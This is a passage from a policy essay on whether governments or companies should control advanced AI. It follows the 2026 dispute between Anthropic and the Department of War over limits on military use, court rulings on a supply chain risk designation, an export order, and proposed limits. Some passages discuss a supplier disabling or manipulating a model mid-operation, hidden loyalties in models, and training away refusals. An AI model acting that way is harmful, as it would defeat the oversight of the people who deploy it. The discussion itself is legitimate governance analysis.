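However, governments have their own reasons to hurry, such as fear of a foreign rival. Their democratic authority also depends on courts, legislatures and elections that can restrain them, and voters would struggle to judge a secret project. That authority is strongest when an elected legislature has settled a question by law. Congress has not decided how far the government may use AI to watch Americans, and a defence secretary's preference has much less democratic authority than a law would.

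The best argument for companies is that they separate control of AI from control of armed force, which matters even if companies are no more trustworthy than governments. Companies that build frontier models have no police, and governments must buy AI from people who can refuse to sell it. Competition also lets customers switch if one company abuses its position. But a refusal depends on the values of a few unelected executives, and it works only if the government has no other supplier.

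### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Most of what follows comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out both sides' emails and memos.

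In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Defense One (2026) reported that in January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into all the Department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, though such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with what AI can do with legally purchased data. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

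The Department objected to a company having any say. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

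Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, gave the Department's fullest reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later told the court that the claim about an approval role referred to a meeting in December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, it is the Department's best point, because no commander should have to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

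Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

Two courts have since reached opposite results, largely because they applied different laws. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. Once Claude is running on the Department's systems, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair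 process. But she left the Department free to end its contracts and choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks was enough, even without a bad motive. The majority also found that the Department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being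 labelled a national security threat.

The courts also disagreed about how Anthropic could enforce its limits on military use. Lin described them as purely contractual, with no technical means behind them, while the appeals court thought Anthropic could enforce them through training. Both concerns are reasonable, because a refusal built into a model restrains a government far better than a promise does, which is also why it worries a commander who depends on the model.

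The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

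Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Department was not using Claude for war, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the military had used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, news outlets also reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

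Anthropic had limited power to check the state. It withheld its consent and made the Department's demand public, but the Department had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. The state had much more power over the company. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and the government did not rebut this. A judge prevented most of that loss, so the effective check on the executive came from another branch of the state.

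### The June export order

The order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone, is a clearer case of a state checking a company. The order, a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick issued it because military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

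The government first let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

Anthropic took both models offline on the day it received the letter (Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)). That speed is an advantage of state power. If a company released a model that was helping people build weapons, no competitor, auditor or customer could make the company withdraw it worldwide within hours.

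But Lutnick faced few checks. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law, because it applied rules about transferring technology to the use of a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The government could use the same power to remove a model because its developer had annoyed the president, and outsiders might not be able to tell that this was the reason.

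The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW. If officials approve the customers for each new frontier model, its first users will be those the government trusts, probably including its own agencies. A policy that began as a check on companies could then give the executive and its favoured partners exclusive access.

### Voluntary commitments and a Pentagon panel

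Companies have also voluntarily accepted some supervision. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June led to a broader voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept it confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

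On 29 September, companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments. Agreements like these give states only a weak check on companies, because a company can break a voluntary promise. When the terms are confidential, outsiders also can't tell whether companies have met them.

The government may still be able to enforce the companies' promises informally, since it has shown that it can take a company's models off the market. That would strengthen the promises, but their strength would then depend on the president's goodwill towards each company. The promises also do not restrain the government.

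Project Meridian, a panel that Hegseth set up the day after the signing, is the clearest case of government and corporate power combining. It recommends future military technology, and its leaders include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. They work under Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued over its secrecy, and that a federal judge ordered the Pentagon in November to preserve its records. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, has told companies that submitting ideas will not help them win contracts.

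Governments need technical advice, and people who build military technology are an obvious source. But in this case the owner of one AI supplier helps decide what the military should want, while the official above him excludes another supplier for setting conditions. If that continued, the government would end up with suppliers who rarely refuse it anything.

### Limits on every custodian

A mixture of public and private control still seems safer than a state monopoly, because more people can object. But in 2026 the executive faced much less restraint than it imposed on companies. Several proposals would limit whoever controls advanced AI, but each limit would work only to the extent that anyone who might remove it is too weak or unwilling to do so.

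| Limit | Mainly restrains | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI for courts and legislatures | The executive | The executive, if it does the buying |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Any one AI company | The defence ministry |
| Outside audits | AI companies | The companies, while audits are voluntary |
| AI that refuses to help with illegal power seizures | Heads of state, generals and company leaders | Whoever trains the model, or a government that demands different training |
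| A duty to share models that are nearly the best | The leading developer | The government |
| Company trusts | Chief executives | Usually the shareholders |

American courts and legislators have already seen how fragile shared access is. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches. On the day of Trump's order, the agency said it would suspend Anthropic's models on its AI platform. Judges and members of Congress would be safer with their own contracts. They also need to know what the executive is doing with AI, and that may be getting harder to find out. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, and to coordinate with the White House on the request, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities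 ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

Buying from several suppliers protects an army from a company that has hidden a loyalty in its models, but it can make things worse when the danger comes from the government. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are five suppliers, each with an independent 70% chance of refusing an abusive request. If the government needs only one of them, as it might for mass surveillance, it has an 83% chance of finding a willing supplier, compared with 30% if there were only one supplier. But if it needs at least three of the five, as it might to turn most of an automated army on the population, its chance falls to 16%. Having several suppliers therefore protects much better against a coup than against surveillance, unless a law holds them all to the same limits.

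Audits currently cover mainly what companies do. Before the Department of War uses a new Claude model, the Department and outside cloud providers test it without Anthropic's supervision. But Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so it might never have learned whether the Department was breaking the two rules in dispute. Auditing what the government does would require inspectors with security clearances who report to Congress or the courts and whom the president cannot fire.

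A rule that AI must not help anyone seize power illegally covers the most actors, because it applies equally to a president, a general and a chief executive. It also seems compatible with a contract for "any lawful use". But the D.C. Circuit's majority focused on what training does to a product rather than the supplier's reasons. On that reading, a secretary of war might call a model a supply chain risk because it refuses illegal orders. Congress could prevent this by requiring such refusals in every system the government buys, so that removing them would take a new law. Even then, anyone with the weights and enough skill could train the refusals away, so the rule also needs audits.

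Under Forethought's sharing proposal, a developer that pulled far ahead would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. This would limit how large a lead anyone could build, but would also spread dangerous abilities more widely. Only a government could enforce this requirement, and a president who was close to the leading company might choose not to.

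A company trust does not restrain a government, and how well it restrains the company depends on its terms. When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who behave badly, but shareholders could also remove the trust's powers if enough of them decided it cost them too much money. Anthropic has had many more shareholders since November.
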